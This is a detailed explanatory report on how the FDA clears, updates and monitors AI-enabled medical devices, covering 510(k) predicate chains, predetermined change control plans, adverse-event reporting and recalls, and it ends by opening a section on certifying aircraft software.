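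The counts of 505 devices and three differ mostly because they are based on different definitions. A performance study measures how often the software is right, while an effectiveness study measures whether using it helps patients. The IDx-DR trial was an unusually careful performance study, but it did not measure whether patients kept their sight.

The audits of FDA summaries cannot show whether a missing number was kept from the public or never reached the FDA. In some cases the FDA surely had it. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency has stated that its review of listed devices includes checking whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use. If so, reviewers looked at demographic data for many of the 660 devices whose summaries contain none. The *JAMA Health Forum* researchers expected most efficacy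 and safety data to be in the summaries but acknowledged that the summaries may be incomplete.

In most cases, though, makers probably never collected evidence of effects on patients' health, because they rarely need it for a 510(k). The Toronto group's search supports this, because a prospective trial would usually appear in a registry or a journal even if the FDA published nothing. In a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the group still warned that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". The group wants the FDA to require makers of Class II and III AI devices to register prospective trials in advance.

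If a product's public summary gives no sample size or test results, a hospital has to rely on the maker's account or run its own test, whether the FDA holds the missing evidence or the company never produced it. The reason matters a great deal for judging the FDA, because publishing evidence it already holds would be much easier than making companies produce more.

### Chains of equivalence

A device that gets 510(k) clearance can become a predicate for later devices, so clearances form chains. IDx-DR started one such chain. Its maker, by then called Digital Diagnostics, obtained a 510(k) clearance for the product in June 2021 and used that version as the predicate for version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022. The company tested version 2.3 on images stored from the 2017 trial. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity 90.1%, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, almost the same as in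 the original trial.

Reusing the images was a sensible way to compare two versions, because both were tested on images from the same patients. But the test could not show how well the new version would work with other staff or a different mix of patients. The images were also a less independent check the second time, as any reused test set would be.

This chain starts with a good trial, but many others do not. About a third of the AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) trace back to predicates without any AI, according to earlier research cited in the *JAMA Health Forum* audit. If the first device in a chain had weak clinical evidence, later devices can have the same problem, because each maker only has to match the previous device.

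Performance can also slip a little at each step. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cases and reviewers accept any successor no more than two percentage points worse than its predicate. (These numbers are invented, and real reviews are less mechanical.) The fifth successor could then find only 80% of cases, even though every comparison looked acceptable. With 150 positive scans and a margin of error of five points, reviewers would have trouble even noticing a two-point drop.

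Special controls can prevent much of this. When the FDA granted the IDx-DR request, it required makers of later devices of the same type to supply clinical performance data, test the device under its expected conditions of use, and report confidence intervals. It also required them to measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. A competing product, AEYE-DS, received 510(k) clearance under these rules in November 2022. Its maker ran a new study of 531 people, with thresholds of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The results were 93% and 91%, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. In this case, a demanding standard of evidence carried over from the first device to the second. However, the special controls do not set a minimum sensitivity, so the FDA must still settle that with each maker.

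The main argument for 510(k) is that most of these products resemble something already in use, so a full trial for each one would be expensive and add little new information. Makers also change their software often. Of the 84 clearances in the second quarter of 2026, 12 used the Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a maker's own device. If each of those changes had needed a 900-patient trial, some makers would have kept selling the old version.

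Defenders of 510(k) review can also point to the holds that the FDA disclosed in its letter refusing the Harrison.ai petition, which suggest that review is stricter than the public summaries imply. In the same letter, the agency argued that its reviews may be one reason makers report so few adverse events and recalls. This is plausible, but the low numbers are weak evidence for it because so many errors go unreported. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of AI devices are uncommon, but that they tend to come soon after clearance and mostly involve devices without clinical validation.

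The case for 510(k) is strongest when the change is small and the predicate was tested in a proper clinical study, as with IDx-DR. It is much weaker when the product is meant to detect new findings or serve new groups of patients and its predicate was cleared on a few hundred stored scans. Outsiders often cannot tell which situation applies, because about half of the summaries in the *JAMA Health Forum* audit did not state the size of the test.

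## Approving changes to a medical model in advance

The maker of a cleared device must file a new 510(k) application before releasing any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For high-risk devices, most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all need a supplement to the original approval. By the end of 2024, makers had filed 53,315 supplements for 1,678 high-risk devices, or about 32 per device, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025). Retraining can change which patients a model gets wrong, so it generally requires one of these filings. A company that retrains its X-ray model every year could have to file every year.

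In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker would list its future changes, and the tests they must pass, in its original application. If a listed change passed its tests, the maker could release it without applying again.

### From a proposal to a law

The FDA authorized its first plans for AI devices in 2020, before any statute mentioned such plans. Congress added section 515C to the device law on 29 December 2022. Under this section, a maker does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The FDA may set performance requirements for such changes, require labelling that explains them, and require the maker to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The section applies to all devices that need a 510(k) or premarket approval, whether or not they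 use AI.

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Al-Faruque (2024) reports in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* that the final version covers AI in general, while the draft concentrated on machine learning, and that it adds a section on tracking versions of a plan. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it describes what reviewers expect.

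The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's web page for the 2025 version does not list any changes. The docket number and the three parts of a plan are the same as before, so the policy does not seem to have changed in substance. Some of the edits may have been administrative, because the 2024 text took its definition of AI from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

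### What a plan contains

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version. If versions differ, a hospital might have a model tuned to its own patients that behaves differently from the one at a neighboring hospital.

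The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components. The examples in the table are invented and refer to the X-ray model for collapsed lungs.

| Component | What the maker describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect, label and store new data, and keep test data apart from training data | 20,000 new X-rays a year, with test images from hospitals that supplied no training images |
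| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and how | New weights, but the same type of model and the same kind of input |
| Performance evaluation | The tests, statistical methods and acceptance criteria | A minimum sensitivity and specificity, overall and for each scanner brand |
| Update procedures | How it will release the update, tell users and, where needed, monitor results | Release to five hospitals first, with a notice on screen |

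A careful maker also plans for rollback, which means returning users to the previous version if the update performs badly in practice. Rollback is easy only if the maker has kept the old version working and can tell quickly that the new one is worse.

The third part is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the model will work less well for some groups of patients, and explains how the tests would catch the problems it foresees. As Carvalho explains, the assessment should also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. For example, a retrained model might give slightly higher scores, and a lower alarm threshold that would have suited the old scores could produce far too many alarms with the new ones.

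FDA reviewers must be satisfied with the device and with every change in the plan. If they find faults in the plan that the maker can't fix, the maker can withdraw the plan and the FDA can still authorize the device. A maker that later wants to alter its plan generally has to file a new application.

### Which changes fit

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for approval in advance. A maker may retrain a model on new data of the same kind to improve its accuracy. It may add new sources of input, such as another brand of scanner, or make limited additions to the input, such as the patient's age. In some cases, it may adapt the device for a particular group within the population for which the FDA has already authorized it, once it has enough data on that group.

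Section 515C requires a change to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA believes that a change should normally also stay within the indications for use, which state more precisely which condition and which patients the device is for, because it would find most changes to the indications hard to assess in advance. The maker of the X-ray model could probably use a plan to support a new scanner, but not to start detecting lung cancer. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorized plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

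The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, including models that learn continuously in use, but it recommends that the maker limit how far they can change. Makers generally lock their models after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that changes over time. Continuous learning is hard to fit into this scheme because a plan relies on testing each version before release, and it is unclear when to test a model that changes every day.

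### Testing an update

Suppose the X-ray company's plan allows yearly retraining on one main condition, that the lower 95% confidence bound on the new model's sensitivity must be above 0.88. (The numbers are again invented.) If the model finds a share *p* of the *n* collapsed lungs in the test set, a simple formula for the bound is

*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The company tests the retrained model on 500 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the model detects 455 of them, or 91%. The bound is about 0.885, so the update passes. If the company had used only 300 cases and the model had detected 273, the sensitivity would still have been 91%, but the bound would have been about 0.878 and the update would have failed. At a measured sensitivity of 91%, the company needs about 350 cases to pass.

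The criterion therefore gives the company a reason to collect a large test set. If it only required a measured sensitivity above 88%, the company would have no such reason, and a bad model could more easily pass by luck on a small test set.

The plan also has to name the formula for the lower confidence bound. If the model finds 274 of 300 cases, the simple formula gives a bound of about 0.881, which passes. The Wilson score method, a common alternative that is usually more reliable for proportions near 100%, gives about 0.876, which fails. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results would have some control over whether the model passed.

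Retries are a bigger problem. Suppose retraining produces models whose true sensitivity is exactly 88%, so none should pass. With 500 cases and the simple formula, each has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such models, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts or makes the criterion stricter with each one.

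If the update fails, the company can't release it under the plan. It can keep selling the old version, which the FDA does not count as a departure from the plan. If the protocol allows, it can retrain the model and try again. It can also file an ordinary application for the new version and argue that the result is good enough. If it releases the failed version anyway, the device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

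The company runs this test itself. FDA reviewers approved the method, perhaps years earlier, but they do not see the result before the update is released. The FDA therefore relies on the company to follow its protocol and keep honest records. This is why the agency puts so much weight on the company's quality system, its internal procedures for controlling and documenting its work. The FDA must refuse a plan for a high-risk device if the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules, and it can refuse one for a 510(k) device if the breach could seriously endanger health.

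### Caption Guidance

Caption Guidance is software that helps a nurse or doctor take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It analyzes the live image, shows the user how to move the probe, and records a clip when the picture is good enough. The FDA granted its De Novo request on 7 February 2020, nearly three years before section 515C became law. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, includes a change control plan.

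In the main study for the original device, eight nurses with no scanning experience each examined 30 patients, and five cardiologists judged whether the pictures were good enough to answer four questions about the heart. The pictures were good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle in 92.5% of examinations, and to answer each of the other three questions in 98.8%.

The plan required much less testing for an update. It called for laboratory work and "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing" of whether the software still gave the right directions for moving the probe. The summary mentions acceptance criteria but does not give them. The FDA also wrote a special control that requires makers of later devices of this type to supply a protocol for future changes. There was no statute on change control plans, so the agency used its existing powers over new device types.

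Caption Health, the maker, soon filed a 510(k) solely to change the plan. The software was identical to the version already on sale, and the FDA cleared the application in September 2020 after a 63-day review. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, the revised plan required the company to lock every new model before release and did not allow models that keep learning in the field.

The FDA (2025) cleared a third, broader version on 15 January 2025, after 30 days. It lets Caption retrain or modify its core algorithms, adjust thresholds, add guidance for more views of the heart, give users new kinds of instruction, and support other screen sizes, including those of mobile devices. The company's public summary gives a reason and a type of test for each change, but not the results needed to pass.

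The 2025 plan added two tests with the software's intended users. One checks that they do as well with a modified version as with the original, and the other checks whether they can still carry out critical tasks. Caption's summary lists both as "not included" in the 2020 plan, so for more than four years the company had permission to change software designed for inexperienced users without either test. This would be reasonable for a small adjustment to a threshold, but it is harder to defend for new guidance on views that a nurse has never tried to capture.

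The plan is also broad. One planned change, "modification of core algorithm(s)", is not very specific, although the FDA recommends specific changes. The indications for use name ten views of the heart, so guidance for further views seems to go beyond them. Caption states in its summary that every planned change stays within the indications but does not explain how.

### Two later plans

Caption also makes software that estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* shows that the FDA created a device type for this product with a change control plan in its name and definition. The FDA (2026) published the formal order for this classification in June 2026. The special controls, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Interpretation Automated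 Ejection Fraction Software*, require the labelling to describe the changes the maker has made, the product's current performance and its version history. In its general guidance, the FDA only recommends this information.

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, is one of the few products with a public account of an update made under a plan. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from about 200 others. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. If this information is missing, version 2 uses the version 1 model. The change is similar to the FDA's example of adding age as an input.

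Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, a paper that lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations. The plan required version 2 to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, as version 1 had done, and to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients:

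| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the test ruled out a serious loss but did not show an improvement. In patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

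The 30% sensitivity requirement was stricter than it sounds for a product that finds 41% of cases, because version 2's result had to be statistically distinguishable from 30%. At the usual one-sided 5% level, version 2 had to find at least 33 of the 83 cases, only one fewer than version 1 had found. The ten-point margin added little to this. With ten times as many patients, the 30% requirement would have been much easier to meet, and the margin would have been the main constraint.

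IMVARIA compared the update with the version that the FDA had authorized. If it does this for every update, small losses in performance cannot accumulate as they can over a chain of 510(k) clearances. But the company reused the patients from the original study, as happened with the later version of IDx-DR, so the test does not show how the update performs at other hospitals or on scanners introduced since 2018, the year of the most recent scans.

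### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports how many AI-enabled devices have these plans. Of the 794 such devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Dabek and colleagues also checked the public documents for four elements of each plan. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were present for 72%. This is better than the reporting of test results in FDA summaries generally, but a summary can mention a protocol without disclosing much of it. Caption's 2025 summary covers all four elements, but not in enough detail to determine whether a particular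 update should have passed.

The number of FDA decisions on AI devices with plans rose from two in 2020 to 13 in 2024, according to a consultant quoted in *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs* by Eglovitch (2025). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that 22 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026 were cleared in 2025. The three-year average of 5.4% therefore understates recent use.

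Most devices with plans are not on the FDA's AI list. Carvalho counted 53 devices with plans at the end of 2024, of which only 15 were AI-enabled. The FDA developed the idea for machine learning, but Congress wrote section 515C to cover all devices, so makers of other products adopted plans too.

### Why so few

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of these plans a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain. They found that makers with different levels of experience had generally been able to get plans authorized, which is some evidence that a maker doesn't need long experience with the FDA process to do so.

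People who have written plans say they take a lot of work. At a conference in May 2025, Cassie Scherer of Medtronic, one of the largest device makers, was enthusiastic about them but called them labour-intensive. Her company had three. She gave no figures for the cost, and such a large company presumably has the resources to write more if they saved it much time.

Makers may also have been waiting for the final guidance. The jump in radiology plans in 2025 fits this explanation, but use of plans was already rising, so the guidance can't explain the whole increase.

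Other explanations are plausible, but no direct evidence supports them. Many makers may seldom retrain their models, or may not know which changes they will want in two years. An ambitious plan also gives FDA reviewers more to question, which could delay the product itself. Some makers may have withdrawn plans for this reason, but a count of authorized plans would not include those.

The ordinary route may also be quick enough. Makers already use the Special 510(k) for some changes, and the FDA took only 30 days to clear Caption's new plan. If a maker can get a single change cleared in a month or two, a plan is worthwhile only if it covers several updates. This probably explains much of why the numbers are low, and it would make them less worrying than "missed opportunity" suggests. A survey of how often makers update their models and what each application costs them would help settle this.

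The FDA itself wants makers to use plans, and recommended them to Harrison.ai when it refused the company's petition for exemptions.

### Who can see the updates

The maker writes the public summary before making any changes, so the summary describes what the maker may change. The FDA's database has a field that shows whether a device has an authorized plan, but the review of radiology devices found that the database and the individual summaries disagreed on this for 9 of 34 devices. The review also found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or stated how much drift would trigger retraining.

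The FDA recommends that makers update the labelling with a description of each change, the data behind it and the product's current performance. Among the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study that described how users would be notified, 70% relied on labelling or instructions for use, 33% on notices in the software, 30% on direct messages and 18% on release notes; some used more than one method. A hospital that buys the product can therefore often follow its changes, but a researcher or patient without access to the labelling may not be able to.

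The January 2025 summary for Caption Guidance does not state whether the company had released any updates under its earlier plans. The indications for use still listed the same ten views as in February 2020, which suggests that the company had not added any, but the core algorithms could have changed several times without any public record. Details of the Fibresolve update are public because people at the company chose to publish a paper.

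The FDA may not know about an update straight away. The maker documents each change and its test results in its quality system, and FDA inspectors can ask to see these records. If the maker later applies to make a change that the plan does not cover, it should summarize the updates it has already made.

An update that only its maker has examined closely can become part of the standard for other companies' products. A competitor can't immediately use an updated device as its predicate, because section 515C requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. If the FDA later clears a new 510(k) for the updated device, however, that version becomes an eligible predicate. Reviewers will look at its current performance then, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether the earlier updates were adequate.

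## Watching medical models in use and recalling them

Once a device is on sale, the FDA learns about its faults mainly from reports by others. A maker has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Makers must also report such events when user error caused them. Importers and hospitals have to report some events, though hospitals need not report malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that these rules date from 1995 and grew out of a system for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

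The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). It also keeps records of recalls, and its inspectors can read a maker's complaint files. Under section 522 of the device law, the agency can order makers of certain devices to collect data on them after sale. The agency has acknowledged that this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, according to *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank.

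### Why drift produces few reports

Most of this system depends on somebody noticing a fault. In an invented example, a hospital X-rays the chests of 20,000 patients a year, 200 of whom have a collapsed lung. The X-ray model flags 90% of these cases and misses 20. After the hospital changes its scanners, the model's sensitivity drifts down to 80%, and it misses 40. A radiologist also reads every X-ray and catches about four in five of the cases the model misses. The number of collapsed lungs that go unnoticed therefore rises from four a year to eight, or one extra patient every three months.

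Different doctors will probably treat those patients, and each doctor knows that a collapsed lung is sometimes missed. The software hasn't crashed or shown an error message. It is quite possible that nobody will send the FDA a report.

A hospital that compared the model's flags with the final diagnoses could detect the drop in sensitivity in about four months. In that time it would see about 70 collapsed lungs. The model would miss an average of seven at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one. An alarm set at 12 misses would catch the drop about 75% of the time, and would go off about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. But someone would have to establish the true diagnosis of every patient, including those the model did not flag, and the FDA's reporting rules do not require hospitals to do this.

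The reports would be hard to use even if people sent more of them. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the reporting tool sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Babic and colleagues argue that typical machine learning problems do not fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. For example, a model may do badly because the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data, or it may do well overall but badly for one racial group.

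Reports also do not show how often people use a product. If the FDA receives 10 reports about a model one year and 20 the next, the model may have become less accurate, or twice as many hospitals may have bought it. The reports rarely include the model's version, which matters more now that a maker can release several versions under one change control plan.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a sample of 823 AI-enabled devices with 510(k) clearance. Two products accounted for 594 of them: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes by mass spectrometry (319) and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth (275). Most of these reports concerned a wrongly identified microbe or a wrong glucose reading. The makers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the counts do not show that the products are worse than others.

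Makers or others had classified 857 of the events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Neither death report gave any reason to blame the device. In another report, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis and later developed serious chest pain. Babic and colleagues cite this report as one whose category does not match its description.

Many reports also lacked basic information:

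| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts in the paper imply 65% for the second row, not 73%, but that is still much higher than for other devices. Without a location, an investigator cannot tell whether the errors come from one hospital with an unusual scanner or from many hospitals.

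Other researchers have also found few reports. The audit of 691 devices discussed earlier, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for only 36 of them, 489 in all. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest may be unrelated to the model, since the list includes whole machines. The person filing a report may also see only a bad result and not know that an algorithm produced it.

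Even a report that clearly concerns the model can be hard for outsiders to assess. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to how data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may well be right, but nobody can check its account from the public reports.

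### What recalls show

Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because somebody has decided that the product needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database as of November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). A recall that covered three devices counted as three events.

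| Cause given by the maker | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

The other two events presumably belong to the study's fifth category, changes made after sale.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) happened within a year of clearance. That figure is a share of recalls, and the study estimates that only 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five.

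The 43% is about double the figure for 510(k) devices overall, but part of the gap may arise because many AI products were new when the study ended in November 2024. Any recall of a device cleared at the start of that year would have counted as early, so a group with many new devices will tend to have a high share of early recalls even if its products are no less reliable. The study reports limited follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

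The study also compared devices by the evidence in their FDA summaries. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recall events each, compared with 1.9 for those validated on existing data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

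The difference between public and private companies was larger. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Their adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times those of private companies, with a confidence interval from 2.4 to 14.6. The study suggests that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. Company size seems to deserve at least as much attention as an explanation, because large companies sell more units and have more staff to find and report faults. They also make many of the scanners on the FDA's list, and a scanner can need a recall for reasons unrelated to its machine learning model.

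The *JAMA Health Forum* study did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, but a later study did. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 12.1% for products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software sold alone.

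Before adjustment, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of devices with one. Much of this difference disappeared after adjusting for hardware and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without. Both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 1% to 13% and 2% to 17%, respectively.

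Clinical validation is probably less strongly linked to recalls than the raw figures suggest, though the data are too sparse to rule out a strong link. Neither study can show that a clinical trial would have prevented a particular recall. Companies that run trials may be more careful in other ways, and the FDA's summary of a product may omit validation that its maker carried out. The *JAMA Health Forum* study also excluded software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so it may have missed some corrections to the models.

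Ren and colleagues also checked whether earlier warnings matched the recalls by searching MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Their search by product name may have missed some entries, but the result suggests that makers often discover faults in other ways, such as through their own testing.

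Problems with how people used the product were prominent in the reports, and a test on stored scans would not find this kind of problem. Of the 31 devices with reports, 12 were recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that the product would use machine learning. According to Reuters, the new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

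By then, TruDi had been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the change, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allegedly involved wrong information about the location of instruments. In one case, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two other patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

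Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. One alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records secret. The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link with TruDi or its AI. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, cannot establish blame on their own, and sometimes describe the same incident more than once. The FDA's parent department told Reuters that the agency applies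 the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

Nobody has publicly shown that the AI caused the injuries. The increase from about three reports a year to about 25 would justify an investigation, but Reuters gives no figures for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation hardly changed. Publicity and lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of instruments, while Acclarent described the machine learning as a tool for labelling anatomy and planning a path. The two functions may interact, but it is unclear from the public reports which part of the system failed.

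An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change, the software version in each reported case, and the system's logs, which might show whether the surgeon was using the AI features. The makers may have much of this information, but MAUDE was not designed to collect it.

### Measuring performance in use

In September 2025 the FDA published a *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices after deployment. The agency acknowledged that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures hospitals and makers already use, where they get their data, what prompts a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. It said it was not proposing any change in policy.

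The American Hospital Association replied that the FDA should add fields to its reporting system for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and actual patients. It wanted makers to monitor their products, and to monitor riskier ones more closely, because hospitals often cannot see how a model works and small or rural ones may lack the staff. This position is partly self-interested, but it describes the problem fairly. However, the maker usually doesn't have the patients' final diagnoses, which are in the hospital's records.

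*Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists FDA scientists' projects on recognizing inputs unlike those in a model's training data, tracking drift, and evaluating a model with patient data from several hospitals. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, another federal programme, which is meant to develop tools that automatically detect and correct a loss of performance.

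The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor AI-enabled devices in real-world use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI plans to recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI's chief executive had described the project in November but did not give the contract's value or name any hospitals, according to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026). If the hospitals record how often they use each product and what the patients turned out to have, the FDA will get the kind of data that MAUDE lacks. But the results are some way off, and the hospitals that volunteer may be better than average at running such software.

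It is less clear whether the FDA has the legal power to require such monitoring widely. It can write monitoring into the conditions for a new device, as it did for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, but most AI products reached the market through ordinary 510(k) clearances. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify any legal changes it needed to oversee AI-enabled devices. Congress then told the agency to report on the powers it needs to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. The report was due in February 2026, 90 days after the agency's 2026 appropriations passed.

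The Congressional Research Service described this requirement in June 2026 but did not say whether the FDA had delivered a report. The agency does not seem to have published one by early December, though it may have answered Congress privately. Its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), though guidance would not give it new powers.

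The FDA cannot monitor every AI-enabled device closely. Coleman and Pencina propose concentrating on devices that could do meaningful harm and are unpredictable, which they define as giving different outputs for the same input. Some of these devices would periodically undergo the tests from their original review again, less often if the results stayed stable. For others, hospitals would use their electronic records to collect data on errors and signs of declining performance. Hospitals with the same product would pool summary results in a registry and alert the FDA and the maker to problems.

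The registry is a good idea because one hospital may see too few cases to notice a change. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to take part voluntarily, partly to avoid being sued over failures. But fear of lawsuits could also discourage makers from taking part, since a patient's lawyer could use a record of errors against them.

Coleman and Pencina's definition of unpredictability is a bigger problem. It seems to exclude most locked models from the extra surveillance, including the X-ray model in the drift example. Repeating that model's original test would not detect the drift, because neither the model nor the old images have changed. Coleman and Pencina would allow further tests on data from hospitals, which could detect it, but only for devices that the scheme had already selected. It would make more sense to select devices by how much harm their errors can do and how likely a doctor is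 to notice those errors.

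## Certifying machine learning for aircraft

An aircraft maker can't rely on users to find faults in its software, because the first sign of a fault may be a plane crash. Aviation authorities therefore want most of the evidence that software is safe before it enters service. For decades they have asked for this evidence in a form that developers cannot produce for a machine learning model.

### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

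Engineers first assign each function to one of five hazard classes based on what would happen if it failed. The class sets the function's design assurance level (DAL), which determines how much evidence the maker must produce. Under DO-178C, the software standard that both the FAA and EASA accept, the level also determines how much of the code the tests must exercise.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | What the tests must exercise |
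|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter on its own |
| Hazardous | B | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| Major | C | Every statement |
| Minor | D | No set share of the code |
| No safety effect | E | Nothing |

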